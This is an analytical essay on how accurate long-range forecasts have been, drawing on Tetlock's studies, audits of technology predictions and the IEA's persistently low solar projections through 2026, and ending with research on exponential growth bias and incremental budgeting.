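As a side exercise to his first study, Tetlock asked some questions that would take decades to settle. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered questions about a similar list, plus 40 questions about border changes and secession. Tetlock and colleagues could not score the last of these forecasts until 2022.

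They compared specialists, who had worked or published on the subject, with well-educated generalists. The scores below average all three horizons.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration | Uncertainty | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.023 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.033 |
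| Borders: generalists | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.038 |

The nuclear specialists and the generalists were both well calibrated. The specialists did better because they could tell which countries to worry about, and their resolution was twice that of the generalists. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, it was a false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

At 25 years the nuclear specialists scored about 0.05, compared with 0.12 for predicting "no change" for every country and 0.10 for knowing the true base rate in advance. On borders, expertise made no difference, and both groups scored about 0.15, only slightly better than the 0.17 for the true base rate. Tetlock and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that scientists understand the engineering of a bomb much better than the causes of secession. If so, specialists in a technology should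 be better at judging whether a device is feasible than whether a government will pay for it or the public will buy it. The RAND space panel of 1964 had much the same trouble.

Combining forecasts helped most at the longest horizon. An algorithm that accounted for differences in forecasters' information did best at 5 and 10 years. At 25 years, a simple average did slightly better, perhaps because forecasters' disagreements at that range were mostly noise.

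The forecasters had more trouble with how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little to match this calculation. The nuclear specialists came closest to matching it.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every nuclear event in the data, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measures how often forecasters gave a country that went nuclear a higher probability than one that didn't. At 25 years the figure was 97% for specialists and still 89% for generalists. The follow-up suggests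 that the questions were easy, that the forecasters were unusually gifted, or most likely some of both. Solar capacity or computing power can grow a thousandfold in 25 years, so expecting little change would not help a forecaster there.

### The defence department's audit

In 2011 the defence department's research and engineering office commissioned a consultancy, the Tauri Group, to check 300 old technology forecasts. This work led to the 2013 paper by Fye and colleagues, who counted a predicted date as correct if it was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. They also tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and horizon, affected its accuracy.

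Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point, even if not on the predicted date. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

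Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, and nothing in the data explained why. Albright had also found that the computing and communication forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's list were more accurate than the rest. Kott and Perconti found that military forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about weapons with physical effects. The pattern is probably real, since it appeared in audits that used different forecasts and scoring rules.

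### The Mullins audit

Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents with forecasts at least ten years ahead for the audit that Mullins published in 2018. One contained no original forecasts. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16, of which 761 were specific enough to assess. They checked 435 and left the rest for lack of time or reliable data.

They judged 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) correct, using the forecaster's own range of dates where there was one and the 30% rule otherwise. The share correct was 37% for technology, 41% for population and 18% for economics.

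| Method | Checked | Correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 10 | 16% |
| All, including two rarely used methods | 435 | 152 | 35% |

Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single document, the 1964 RAND study, which had long horizons and often vague wording. The row for expert sourcing therefore mostly describes one group of people in one year, and is weak evidence that trends beat experts by three to one. Mullins's significance test treats the 61 forecasts as independent, although the same panels, with the same assumptions about government spending, produced nearly all of them.

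The result for quantitative trends also depends heavily on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which got 19 of its 28 forecasts right. Without it, the hit rate falls from 48% to 37%, barely above the average for the whole audit. In the same category, a United Nations study of agriculture got only 2 of 10 right.

The audit also does not support the earlier conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Only about a third of the events that experts predicted had happened at all, compared with about two-thirds for quantitative trends. This comparison has the same weakness, since it again mostly compares RAND's forecasts with those of NASA and the United Nations.

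Mullins also reports that every method beat a random guess, which she estimates would be right 21% of the time, but expert sourcing scored below 21%. Her test could show only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and she counted a method as successful if it was not. In an appendix that uses a slightly different count and keeps the most extreme errors, the experts were significantly worse than guessing. The 21% estimate is also doubtful because it assumes that every predicted event happens within a 59-year period. Many never happened, and a random guess would have been wrong about those too.

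### Horizon and direction in the Mullins audit

Forecasts ten years ahead were right 34% of the time, forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead 33%, and forecasts more than 20 years ahead 36%. Fye and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but their sample included short-range forecasts. The 30% rule also allows larger errors at longer horizons, so similar hit rates don't mean forecasters could date distant events as precisely as near ones.

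Among 236 forecasts of events that did happen, Mullins found no overall tendency to predict them too early or too late. The forecasts missed by about six years on average, but early and late errors mostly cancelled out, leaving an average signed error of only about one year. The calculation leaves out 187 forecasts with no date of arrival, many of them for events that forecasters expected by 2000 but that still hadn't happened when Mullins checked.

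The omission matters most for the expert forecasts. Their average covers only the predicted events that happened, which came six years earlier than the experts had said, so the experts look too cautious. It leaves out fusion power and the other inventions that never arrived. Counting those as late would make the RAND panels look optimistic, and would probably shift the result for the whole audit in the same direction.

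### Why the hit rates differ so much

Kott and Perconti's average grade for military forecasts was 0.76, compared with Mullins's 37% for technology. The difference in scoring rules would produce a large gap even for identical forecasts. Kott and Perconti's judges gave partial credit, and they asked whether a statement was true in 2020, so a forecast could count as true even if the weapon appeared many years earlier than predicted. The 30% rule counts such a forecast as a miss. Part of the gap may also reflect better forecasts, because the military ones dated from the 1990s and looked only 20 to 30 years ahead.

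Suppose somebody in 1990 predicted five devices for 2010. The table scores them in 2026 under three rules.

| Device arrived in | Available by 2010 | Within 30% of the horizon (2004–2016) | Arrived at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | correct | wrong | correct |
| 2005 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2012 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 2022 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Not yet | wrong | wrong | wrong |
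| Hit rate | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The 40% in the first two columns comes from different devices. An army that wants to know what an enemy might have by 2010 should use the first rule, because a device that arrives early is at least as dangerous as one that arrives on time. A company building a factory to open in 2010 needs the 30% rule or something stricter. The last rule suits a research funder deciding which subjects are worth pursuing.

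### Scoring science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) defends people who make long-range predictions. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test forecasters who weren't famous for having been right. He chose the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked a consultancy, Arb Research, to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb went through 475 essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. The results below cover predictions at least 30 years ahead.

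| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Technology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1960 Clarke thought that factories might be using fusion power to extract metals from seawater by the end of the century.

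Hit rates depend heavily on how ambiguous predictions are treated. Asimov's 73% for technology comes from 11 correct and 4 incorrect predictions, excluding 8 ambiguous ones. If those 8 count as wrong, his hit rate falls to 48%. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

Even verdicts on clear forecasts can be disputed. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Arb marked this incorrect. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's essay objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years after the forecast, so the mark makes sense only if "space travel" meant something more, such as flights for ordinary passengers.

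Arb had no baseline, so its scorers rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for common knowledge, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to extrapolate. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Clarke was right 58% of the time and Asimov 48%, but Heinlein was right on only 1 of 17. These ratings are partly guesswork, because it is hard to judge decades later what would have surprised people in 1950. Karnofsky disagreed when Arb lowered the rating of Clarke's forecast that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth.

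Karnofsky concludes that the three writers were mediocre but not clueless, and that people often get 40–50% of interesting long-range predictions right while sounding far too confident. He was answering critics of his own argument that artificial intelligence could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in the result. He thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than the three writers' casual remarks because today's forecasters put in more work and state probabilities. That is reasonable, but his data don't measure how much the extra work helps.

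Karnofsky also cites audits of predictions by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for extrapolating exponential trends. About as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right as wrong, but for 2019 the wrong ones outnumbered the right ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky considers Kurzweil's predictions too aggressive overall.

The choice of forecasters can also affect how accurate forecasts appear. Dan Luu, a programmer, reviewed people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their record much worse than Karnofsky suggests. People usually get onto such a list by making striking claims about the future, whereas Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were famous for their stories.

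## Official solar power projections against actual growth, 2000 to 2026

Audits like Mullins's score each old prediction once. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments on energy, publishes new projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*, so anyone can plot successive editions on one chart, as with NERC's forecasts of American electricity demand. NERC's forecasts tended to be too high, but the IEA's projections for solar power mostly lie far below the actual figures.

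### Flat projections and rising additions

The world added roughly 0.3 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2000. In 2025 it added 605 GW, according to the IEA count in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Annual additions grew by a factor of about 2,000 over that period, an average of 36% a year.

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, has for years charted the IEA's projections of annual solar additions, the capacity installed each year. A typical edition starts from the latest actual figure and then stays roughly flat. The next edition starts higher and stays flat again. With flat additions, total capacity still rises, but by the same amount every year, so growth changes from exponential to linear as soon as the projection begins.

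For the 2010 and 2012 editions, the yearly figures below are averages worked out from the total capacity that the IEA projected.

| Edition | Scenario | Projected additions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | New Policies | about 11 GW a year, reaching a total of 180 GW in 2024 | total reached 180 GW around the start of 2015 |
| 2012 | New Policies | about 22 GW a year, reaching a total of just over 600 GW in 2035 | total passed 600 GW in about 2019 |
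| 2018 | New Policies | around 100 GW a year to 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2023 | Stated Policies | 500 GW in 2030 | about 540 GW in 2024 |
| 2025 | Current Policies | average of 540 GW a year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025; probably less in 2026 |
| 2026 | Central scenario | about 600 GW a year to 2040 | too early to judge |

The figure for 2026 is approximate and comes from *Predicting Solar*, a post by a pseudonymous blogger, Cremieux.

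Solar capacity grew about three times as fast as the IEA projected in 2010 and 2012. Even a forecast that the world would keep adding about 30 GW a year, as it had in 2011, would have been more accurate than the 2012 projection, which had additions averaging less than that over the following decades.

Some editions did project growth in annual solar additions. In the 2020 edition's central scenario, additions set a new record every year after 2022, and in the 2023 edition they more than doubled between 2022 and 2030. Actual additions passed the 2023 edition's figure for 2030 in 2024. A failure to project growth therefore can't fully explain the IEA's errors.

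### Why additions stop growing in the scenarios

Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, looked for an explanation in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, which compares the 2017 and 2018 editions. Each IEA scenario assumes a set of government policies. In those years, the Current Policies Scenario assumed that policies would lapse on their expiry dates, while the New Policies Scenario assumed that governments would renew them. The Sustainable Development Scenario assumed more ambitious policies.

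In the 2017 edition, renewing policies almost doubled projected annual solar installations in 2040, and the more ambitious policies roughly doubled them again. Policy therefore made almost a fourfold difference, while two decades of technical progress in the New Policies Scenario made very little difference. Koomey concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar power, and perhaps the only one.

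If that is right, additions can rise only when governments strengthen their policies. The scenarios exclude any strengthening beyond what governments have already planned, so projected additions soon level off. By the following year, some governments have adopted stronger policies, and the IEA starts its new projection from a higher level.

Koomey objected that this reasoning contradicts itself. Solar installations had grown quickly for a decade under the policies of the time. If those policies caused the growth, keeping them should produce more growth, but in the New Policies Scenario growth stops even though governments keep the policies.

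Koomey also objected that the projections ignored the effect of falling costs. On his figures for the experience curve, the cost of solar panels falls 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 GW of solar panels at the end of 2018, so adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would have multiplied the total by five, which is 2.3 doublings. Panels would then have cost 40–50% less. With costs that much lower, annual demand would probably have grown rather than stayed at 100 GW.

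One possible reason is that panels in the same region all produce most of their power around midday. As their number grows, extra panels are worth less unless people store the electricity or use more of it at that time. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained a fixed limit on how much variable power a grid could take. He had helped to study the model that the US Energy Information Administration used for its 1999 outlook, and recalled finding about three layers of arbitrary limits that held wind power back even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. But he inferred the IEA's limit from its published results, and called it only a possible explanation.

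The 2025 edition gives some support to his suspicion. According to pv magazine, annual additions in its Current Policies Scenario stall at about the 2024 level, largely because solar power becomes harder to integrate into grids. This difficulty does limit growth in some places, but nobody has been good at predicting when it will. Cremieux estimated the ceiling on solar's share of electricity by fitting S-curves to countries' shares. The estimate was 6% with data up to 2015, 9% with data up to 2020 and 22% with today's data. Each time, the leading country had already passed it. Adding such a ceiling to a simple trend would have made ten-year forecasts four to seven times worse.

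### The review of thirty years of editions

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022. In their summary for pv magazine, they report that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of renewable energy, above all solar power, were much too low.

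The IEA's good record on demand shows that it was not generally poor at modelling energy, but demand was also easier to forecast. World energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, slightly below the average of the previous decade. At that rate it rises by only 14% in ten years, so even a forecast of no change would be only 12% too low. Solar power also supplied so little of the world's energy for most of the period that a solar forecast could be wrong by a factor of several without much effect on the forecast of total demand.

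Lopez and colleagues also criticize the IEA's Net Zero Emissions scenario, which works backwards from a climate target. In the 2022 edition, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, but by their count the world was already adding 593 GW in 2024. The comparison suggests that the IEA's most ambitious scenario was cautious about how fast people can build solar plants, though it doesn't reveal a forecasting error, because the scenario describes one way to reach a target.

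The reviewers publish rival scenarios, which their criticism also supports. The IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario has 15.5 terawatts (TW, or thousand GW) of solar capacity in 2050, meeting 18% of the world's primary energy demand. The reviewers' scenario has 63.4 TW, meeting 69%. They assume industry will use cheap solar electricity to make hydrogen and synthetic fuels, and car and household batteries will help balance the grid. They think the IEA's model counts only utility-scale batteries.

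The critics also expect annual additions worldwide to reach 1 TW between 2025 and 2030, and possibly 3 TW during the 2030s. If additions in 2026 are about 550 GW, they would have to grow by 16% a year to reach 1 TW in 2030, so the critics' projections could turn out too high.

### "None of them"

The IEA rejects the accusation. In the questions and answers accompanying its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it asks which of its scenarios forecasts the future and answers "None of them". The Stated Policies Scenario, the successor to New Policies, includes governments' announced plans only where detailed measures back them up. The IEA says these plans will inevitably change, and that it doesn't try to guess how. It says solar power outgrew past projections because governments adopted major new policies after publication, and gives the example of China, which greatly strengthened its solar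 policies after 2007. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) repeats that none of the agency's scenarios is a forecast.

This is a fair account of what a projection is, and the example is a good defence of the editions published before 2007. It is a weaker defence of the 2012 edition, because by then the IEA had seen five years of stronger Chinese policy and still projected average additions below the current level. The IEA had good reason to expect its assumption to fail again, just as the US Energy Information Administration had good reason to doubt that tax credits would expire on schedule.

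The IEA's separate reports on renewable energy provide a better test because they contain actual forecasts, which look about five years ahead. If fixed policies were the only reason for the low figures in the *Outlook*, these forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low.

The IEA's forecasts were repeatedly too low, even when the agency was free to anticipate new policies. The 2022 report raised the forecast for renewable capacity by almost 30% from the year before, and the 2023 report raised it by another third. The 2022 report expected the world to add almost 1,500 GW of solar power over the six years from 2022 to 2027, but the world added about 1,800 GW in the first four of those years.

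The blogger Cremieux compared the IEA's estimates with a simple method that takes the capacity installed so far in the current year and extends the recent trend. When run on past years with only the data available at the time, the method was off by 21% on average, about half the error of the IEA's estimates. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Cremieux tried many variations before choosing it.

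Counting planned projects worked better in the United States, where developers must register every plant of at least one megawatt. Cremieux tried thirteen rules, and projecting from the previous year's construction missed by much more than using the register. Counting planned projects failed badly in Britain, where the planning database records permissions. The database pointed to 17 GW of new solar power in 2025, but developers built less than 1 GW. Some countries therefore have better information about solar construction, but no equally good register exists for the whole world.

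### Commercial forecasters

Companies that sell forecasts to the solar industry have no reason to assume that policy won't change, but their forecasts were also too low. At the start of 2023, BloombergNEF, a research firm, expected the world to install about 316 GW that year. It raised its forecast to 413 GW near the end of the year, and later counted 444 GW. SolarPower Europe, a trade association that might be expected to favour high numbers, published a central forecast of 341 GW in the middle of 2023 and later counted 452 GW.

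Both forecasts were off by 25% or more within a single year. According to SolarPower Europe, the market grew by 85% that year, which would have been hard for anyone to foresee. The commercial forecasters' errors were still much smaller than those in the IEA's long-term projections, partly because these forecasters update several times a year and don't look as far ahead. Their errors also suggest that the IEA's treatment of policy was only one reason its projections were too low.

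By 2025 the commercial forecasts had caught up with actual growth. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026), an annual survey from the European Commission's research centre, reports 697 GW of new capacity that year, near the top of the forecasts' range of 630 to 706 GW.

### Counting what people install

The published totals for solar capacity added in 2025 are 605 GW from the IEA, 634 GW in Cremieux's data, 664 GW from SolarPower Europe and 697 GW from Jäger-Waldau. The highest is 15% above the lowest, a gap as large as many of the yearly changes that forecasters try to predict.

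Much of the difference comes from how people measure capacity. A panel produces direct current (DC), and an inverter converts it to the alternating current (AC) that grids use. Developers often install more panels than the inverter can handle at full sun to make better use of the grid connection. A plant with 140 megawatts of panels and a 100-megawatt inverter counts as 140 megawatts in DC statistics and 100 in AC statistics. Jäger-Waldau reports ratios of panel to inverter capacity of up to two. Comparing a forecast in one unit with an outcome in the other can therefore make the forecast look much more or less accurate than it was.

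Official statistics also miss small systems. The IEA's 2026 *Outlook* found that Africa imported about 26 GW of solar equipment in 2025 but reported only about 10 GW of installations, according to Mail & Guardian's *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (2026). Some of the equipment was in warehouses, and some was re-exported. Satellite images showed over 50% more large solar plants than the official records, but almost 30 GW of the imports since 2020 remained unexplained. If the entire 16 GW gap in 2025 consisted of unreported installations, it would add less than 3% to the world total. That is too little to change the long record, but the projections were probably slightly further below actual growth than the official figures show.

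### The cut of October 2025

In October 2025, after years of raising its forecasts, the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth from 2025 to 2030 by about 5%. Solar power accounted for more than 70% of the reduction, according to the IEA's *Renewable electricity* (2025). The IEA cut its forecast for the United States by almost 50% for renewables as a whole and almost 40% for solar power, because the government was ending tax credits early and restricting both foreign suppliers and permits on federal land.

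The new forecast was still for about 3.6 TW of added solar capacity over the six years. Its figure for 2025, nearly 600 GW, almost exactly matched the IEA's own count, but most of the year had already passed when the forecast was made. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* notes that the same forecast showed additions falling to just over 500 GW in 2026.

A month later, the 2025 *Outlook* projected that solar additions would average 540 GW a year to 2035, 11% below the additions in 2025. To critics, this looked like another forecast of flat annual additions when actual additions were rising.

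### Did additions fall in 2026?

The IEA's latest renewables report, published in November 2026, forecasts 3.6 TW of additions from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). This averages 600 GW a year, almost the same as the previous report implied for 2026 to 2030. The 2026 *Outlook* followed later that month, during a severe disruption of oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. It projects that solar panels will generate more electricity than coal plants by 2035 if governments carry out their announced policies (Hindustan Times, *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, 2026). Solar power can overtake coal without any growth in yearly additions. Solar generation rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, to about 2,800, and ten more increases of that size would bring it to 8,800 by 2035.

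Final figures for 2026 aren't available yet, but most of the evidence points to a fall, which would be the first in over twenty years.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarPower Europe | 664 GW | 612 GW | −8% |
| IEA | 605 GW | 547 GW | −10% |
| Cremieux | 634 GW | 515 GW | −19% |

The SolarPower Europe forecast, reported in pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW*, dates from June. The other two figures for 2026 come from Cremieux's November post, written when nine months of Chinese data were available. China connected 111 GW from January to September, 54% less than in the same months of 2025. pv magazine's *Global solar nears 650 GW in 2026* (2026) gives a higher forecast of about 650 GW. That is above the IEA's total for 2025 but below SolarPower Europe's, so without the same forecaster's figure for 2025, it's unclear whether this forecast implies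 a rise or a fall.

The slowdown began before 2026. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports that annual additions grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Each rate is about three-eighths of the one before. A damped trend that continued this pattern would have given a rise of about 4.5% in 2026, so even a forecast that assumed the slowdown would continue would probably have been too high. A simple trend rule that Cremieux tested gave 772 GW, about 50% above the 515 GW estimate, and the IEA's 600 GW a year is 17% above it.

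Even if additions fell in 2026, the older projections would still be too low. Additions would have to drop by more than four-fifths from the IEA's 2026 forecast, and stay there, to match the 100 GW a year projected in the 2018 edition. The charge that the IEA persistently underestimated solar power is well supported for the editions from 2010 to 2023. It isn't yet established for the 2025 and 2026 editions, and I think critics who add those two projections to the old chart as further proof are assuming that they will also turn out too low.

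The IEA's reasoning also deserves more credit than Koomey gave it, given what caused the fall. Chinese developers had rushed to connect plants in 2025 before the government changed how it priced their electricity, and construction collapsed afterwards. Policy evidently has a large effect on when people build. Some of the fall therefore occurred because plants that would have opened in 2026 opened in 2025 instead.

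Other forecasters now also expect a plateau. InfoLink, a consulting firm, expects annual additions to settle at around 700 GW (DC) over the next decade, according to Down To Earth's *Global energy storage additions to reach 1,500 GWh by 2035*. It expects most demand to come from electricity users rather than government programmes, unlike the older IEA scenarios as Koomey read them. Cremieux's model projects that growth will resume, with additions of 780 to 940 GW in 2030, but gives a one-in-five chance that they will be 600 GW or less.

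China's official plans are a poor guide to which of these is right. Its new five-year plan implies installing 220 GW (AC) a year up to 2030, compared with the 315 GW it installed in 2025. But China reached the previous plan's 2030 target in 2024.

Panel makers, unlike the IEA, expected solar to grow faster than it did and built too much capacity, as American utilities did in the 1970s. At the end of 2025 the world's factories could produce 1,635 GW of panels a year, more than twice the amount installed. Some of those production lines are obsolete, but Jäger-Waldau judges that even the competitive ones can make far more panels than the market needs. Over 90% of the major Chinese manufacturers reported losses in 2026, according to Business Today's *India saved $100 billion on fossil fuel imports in last 15 years*.

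## Why institutions plan on straight lines

In the same solar market, panel makers built too many factories while the IEA projected too few installations. An explanation of straight-line planning therefore has to account for why some institutions overestimate growth and others underestimate it. The most common explanation is that people, and therefore the institutions they run, are bad at picturing exponential growth.

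### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published an experiment in which American students saw a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. The students had to predict by intuition what the index would be five years later. It multiplies by about 2.72 every year, so the correct answer is 22,026.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe such answers with a simple formula. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extrapolate it as though the factor were

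α × e^(βb),

where β is the share of the true exponent that they take into account and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. Someone who extrapolates perfectly has a value of 1 for both. In the 1975 experiments, β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs.

For the pollution index, b is 1. A student with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would predict about 400, and one with an α of 1.1 would predict about 650. A straight line that repeats the last increase gives 613. The typical error was therefore about as large as a straight-line forecast's. People with experience of growth processes gave higher answers, but mainly because they were more willing to name large numbers. They were hardly any better at telling fast growth from slow.

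Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and criticises later researchers for citing it without checking it. The bias itself doesn't depend on that study, because other researchers have found it with other tasks. Armstrong (1986), in *Research on Forecasting*, asked 20 business students how thick a piece of paper would be after 40 folds. Thirteen said less than a foot, five said between a foot and a mile, and two said between one mile and 2,000. Paper a tenth of a millimetre thick would in fact reach about 110,000 kilometres. (Armstrong says it would reach the Moon, which takes two more folds.)

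The bias also affects decisions about money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) measured it using people's errors on an interest-rate question in American household surveys. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, as one would expect of people who underestimate compound interest, and this held after accounting for many other differences between households. At 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $7,600 in thirty years, but someone who ignores interest on the interest would expect $3,100.

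### Which corrections worked

During the first wave of Covid-19, Schonger and Sele tested whether presenting growth differently could reduce the bias (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). They questioned 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. They learned either that cases grew by 26% a day or that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million.

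| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

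In *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), students who were told that 974 cases were growing by 26% a day gave a median estimate of 15,000 cases after a month. This was not far above a straight line, since adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600. Giving students doubling times instead of growth rates brought the median much closer to the correct answer, and asking them for a date removed the error from the median. Of the students who saw growth rates, 83% thought that most of the others would answer too low, but knowing about the bias did not protect them from it.

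*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in March 2020. In one, people guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%, even though it had already happened and was constantly in the news. A three-sentence warning reduced the bias in another group.

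In the last study, everyone knew that cases doubled every three days and had to predict the number 15 days ahead. People who first estimated the number at three-day intervals gave final answers 173% higher than people who estimated only the final number. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments. Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that going year by year made no difference in them. The likely reason for the conflict is that each step in the Covid study was exactly one doubling long, so people only had to double a number five times and did not have to work out the growth rate.

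People predicted growth less accurately when they were given more data. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 Dutch psychology students the same growth, from 3 to 148, as a series of three, five or seven numbers. Predictions were about three times as high with three numbers as with seven, probably because the jumps between the numbers were larger. But seeing fewer numbers mostly made the students more willing to give a large answer. It did not make them more sensitive to the rate of growth, so showing people fewer numbers would also raise their forecasts of things that grow slowly.

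People extrapolated more accurately when a rising quantity was inverted so that it fell, as when population growth is shown as shrinking land per person. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series to extrapolate, and the best quarter of the students got them right. A straight line would have taken many of these series below zero, so the students can't simply have been drawing straight lines.

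In this experiment, the values that fit the median student in one set of series imply that someone shown a price falling by 10% a year, as solar panel prices did, would expect it to fall by about 13%. Exponential growth bias therefore does not explain why so many energy models overestimated the future cost of solar power.

### Can an individual bias affect a computer model?

A computer compounds growth correctly if someone gives it a growth rate. American utilities correctly compounded 7% annual growth in their forecasts for decades, but they wrongly assumed that the rate would last. At such modest rates, ignoring compounding causes little error at first. After five years of 7% growth, a quantity that starts at 100 reaches 140, while a straight-line forecast gives 135. After ten years of 40% growth, it reaches 2,893, while a straight-line forecast gives 500.

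The bias could still enter through decisions people make about the model. They choose the growth rate, set limits on how fast companies can build, and decide whether a result looks too strange to publish. An analyst who intuitively finds a hundredfold increase absurd may add a limit to prevent it. Koomey remembered finding arbitrary limits on wind power in an American model. This bias could explain them, but so could an honest worry about the grid.

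*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, notes that even people with an advanced mathematical education show the bias. But the experiments asked for quick, intuitive answers, usually without a calculator, whereas an agency's staff have months to work and can use spreadsheets. None of these studies observed professional forecasters choosing the assumptions for a model, the step at which the bias would have to affect a forecast.

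### Budgets based on last year's

Institutions may also plan for slow change because of how they make decisions. In 1959 the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot compare every possible policy, so they compare a few that differ slightly from the present one. Aaron Wildavsky applied this idea to government budgets in 1964. He argued that an agency's budget depends mostly on what it received the year before, and that politicians concentrate on the small increase or cut. Reviewing every programme from the beginning each year would take too long and reopen every old dispute.

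Wildavsky and two colleagues later tested this on the budgets of 56 US civilian agencies from 1947 to 1963. Simple rules fitted most of the budgets well. Typically, an agency asked for a roughly constant percentage of its last appropriation, and Congress granted a roughly constant percentage of the request.

Budgets like these, which might rise by 5% every year, grow exponentially but slowly. If the number of people using a service grows by 40% a year and the cost per user stays constant, a budget that covers the full cost today and rises by 5% a year will cover only about a quarter of it after five years. The gap opens because the agency bases each budget increase on the previous budget instead of on growth in the cost of the service.

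Incremental budgeting can't explain the large jumps in spending that governments make in wars and emergencies. It is also evidence only of how governments spend. A minister may expect demand to quadruple and still be unable to get more than a 5% increase from the treasury.

### Baselines that assume current law

Some institutions must assume that policy will not change. The US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, generally has to base its projections on current law. From 2003 to 2014, Congress repeatedly postponed scheduled cuts to doctors' payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The office still had to include the cuts in its baseline, although Congress was clearly unlikely to let them happen.

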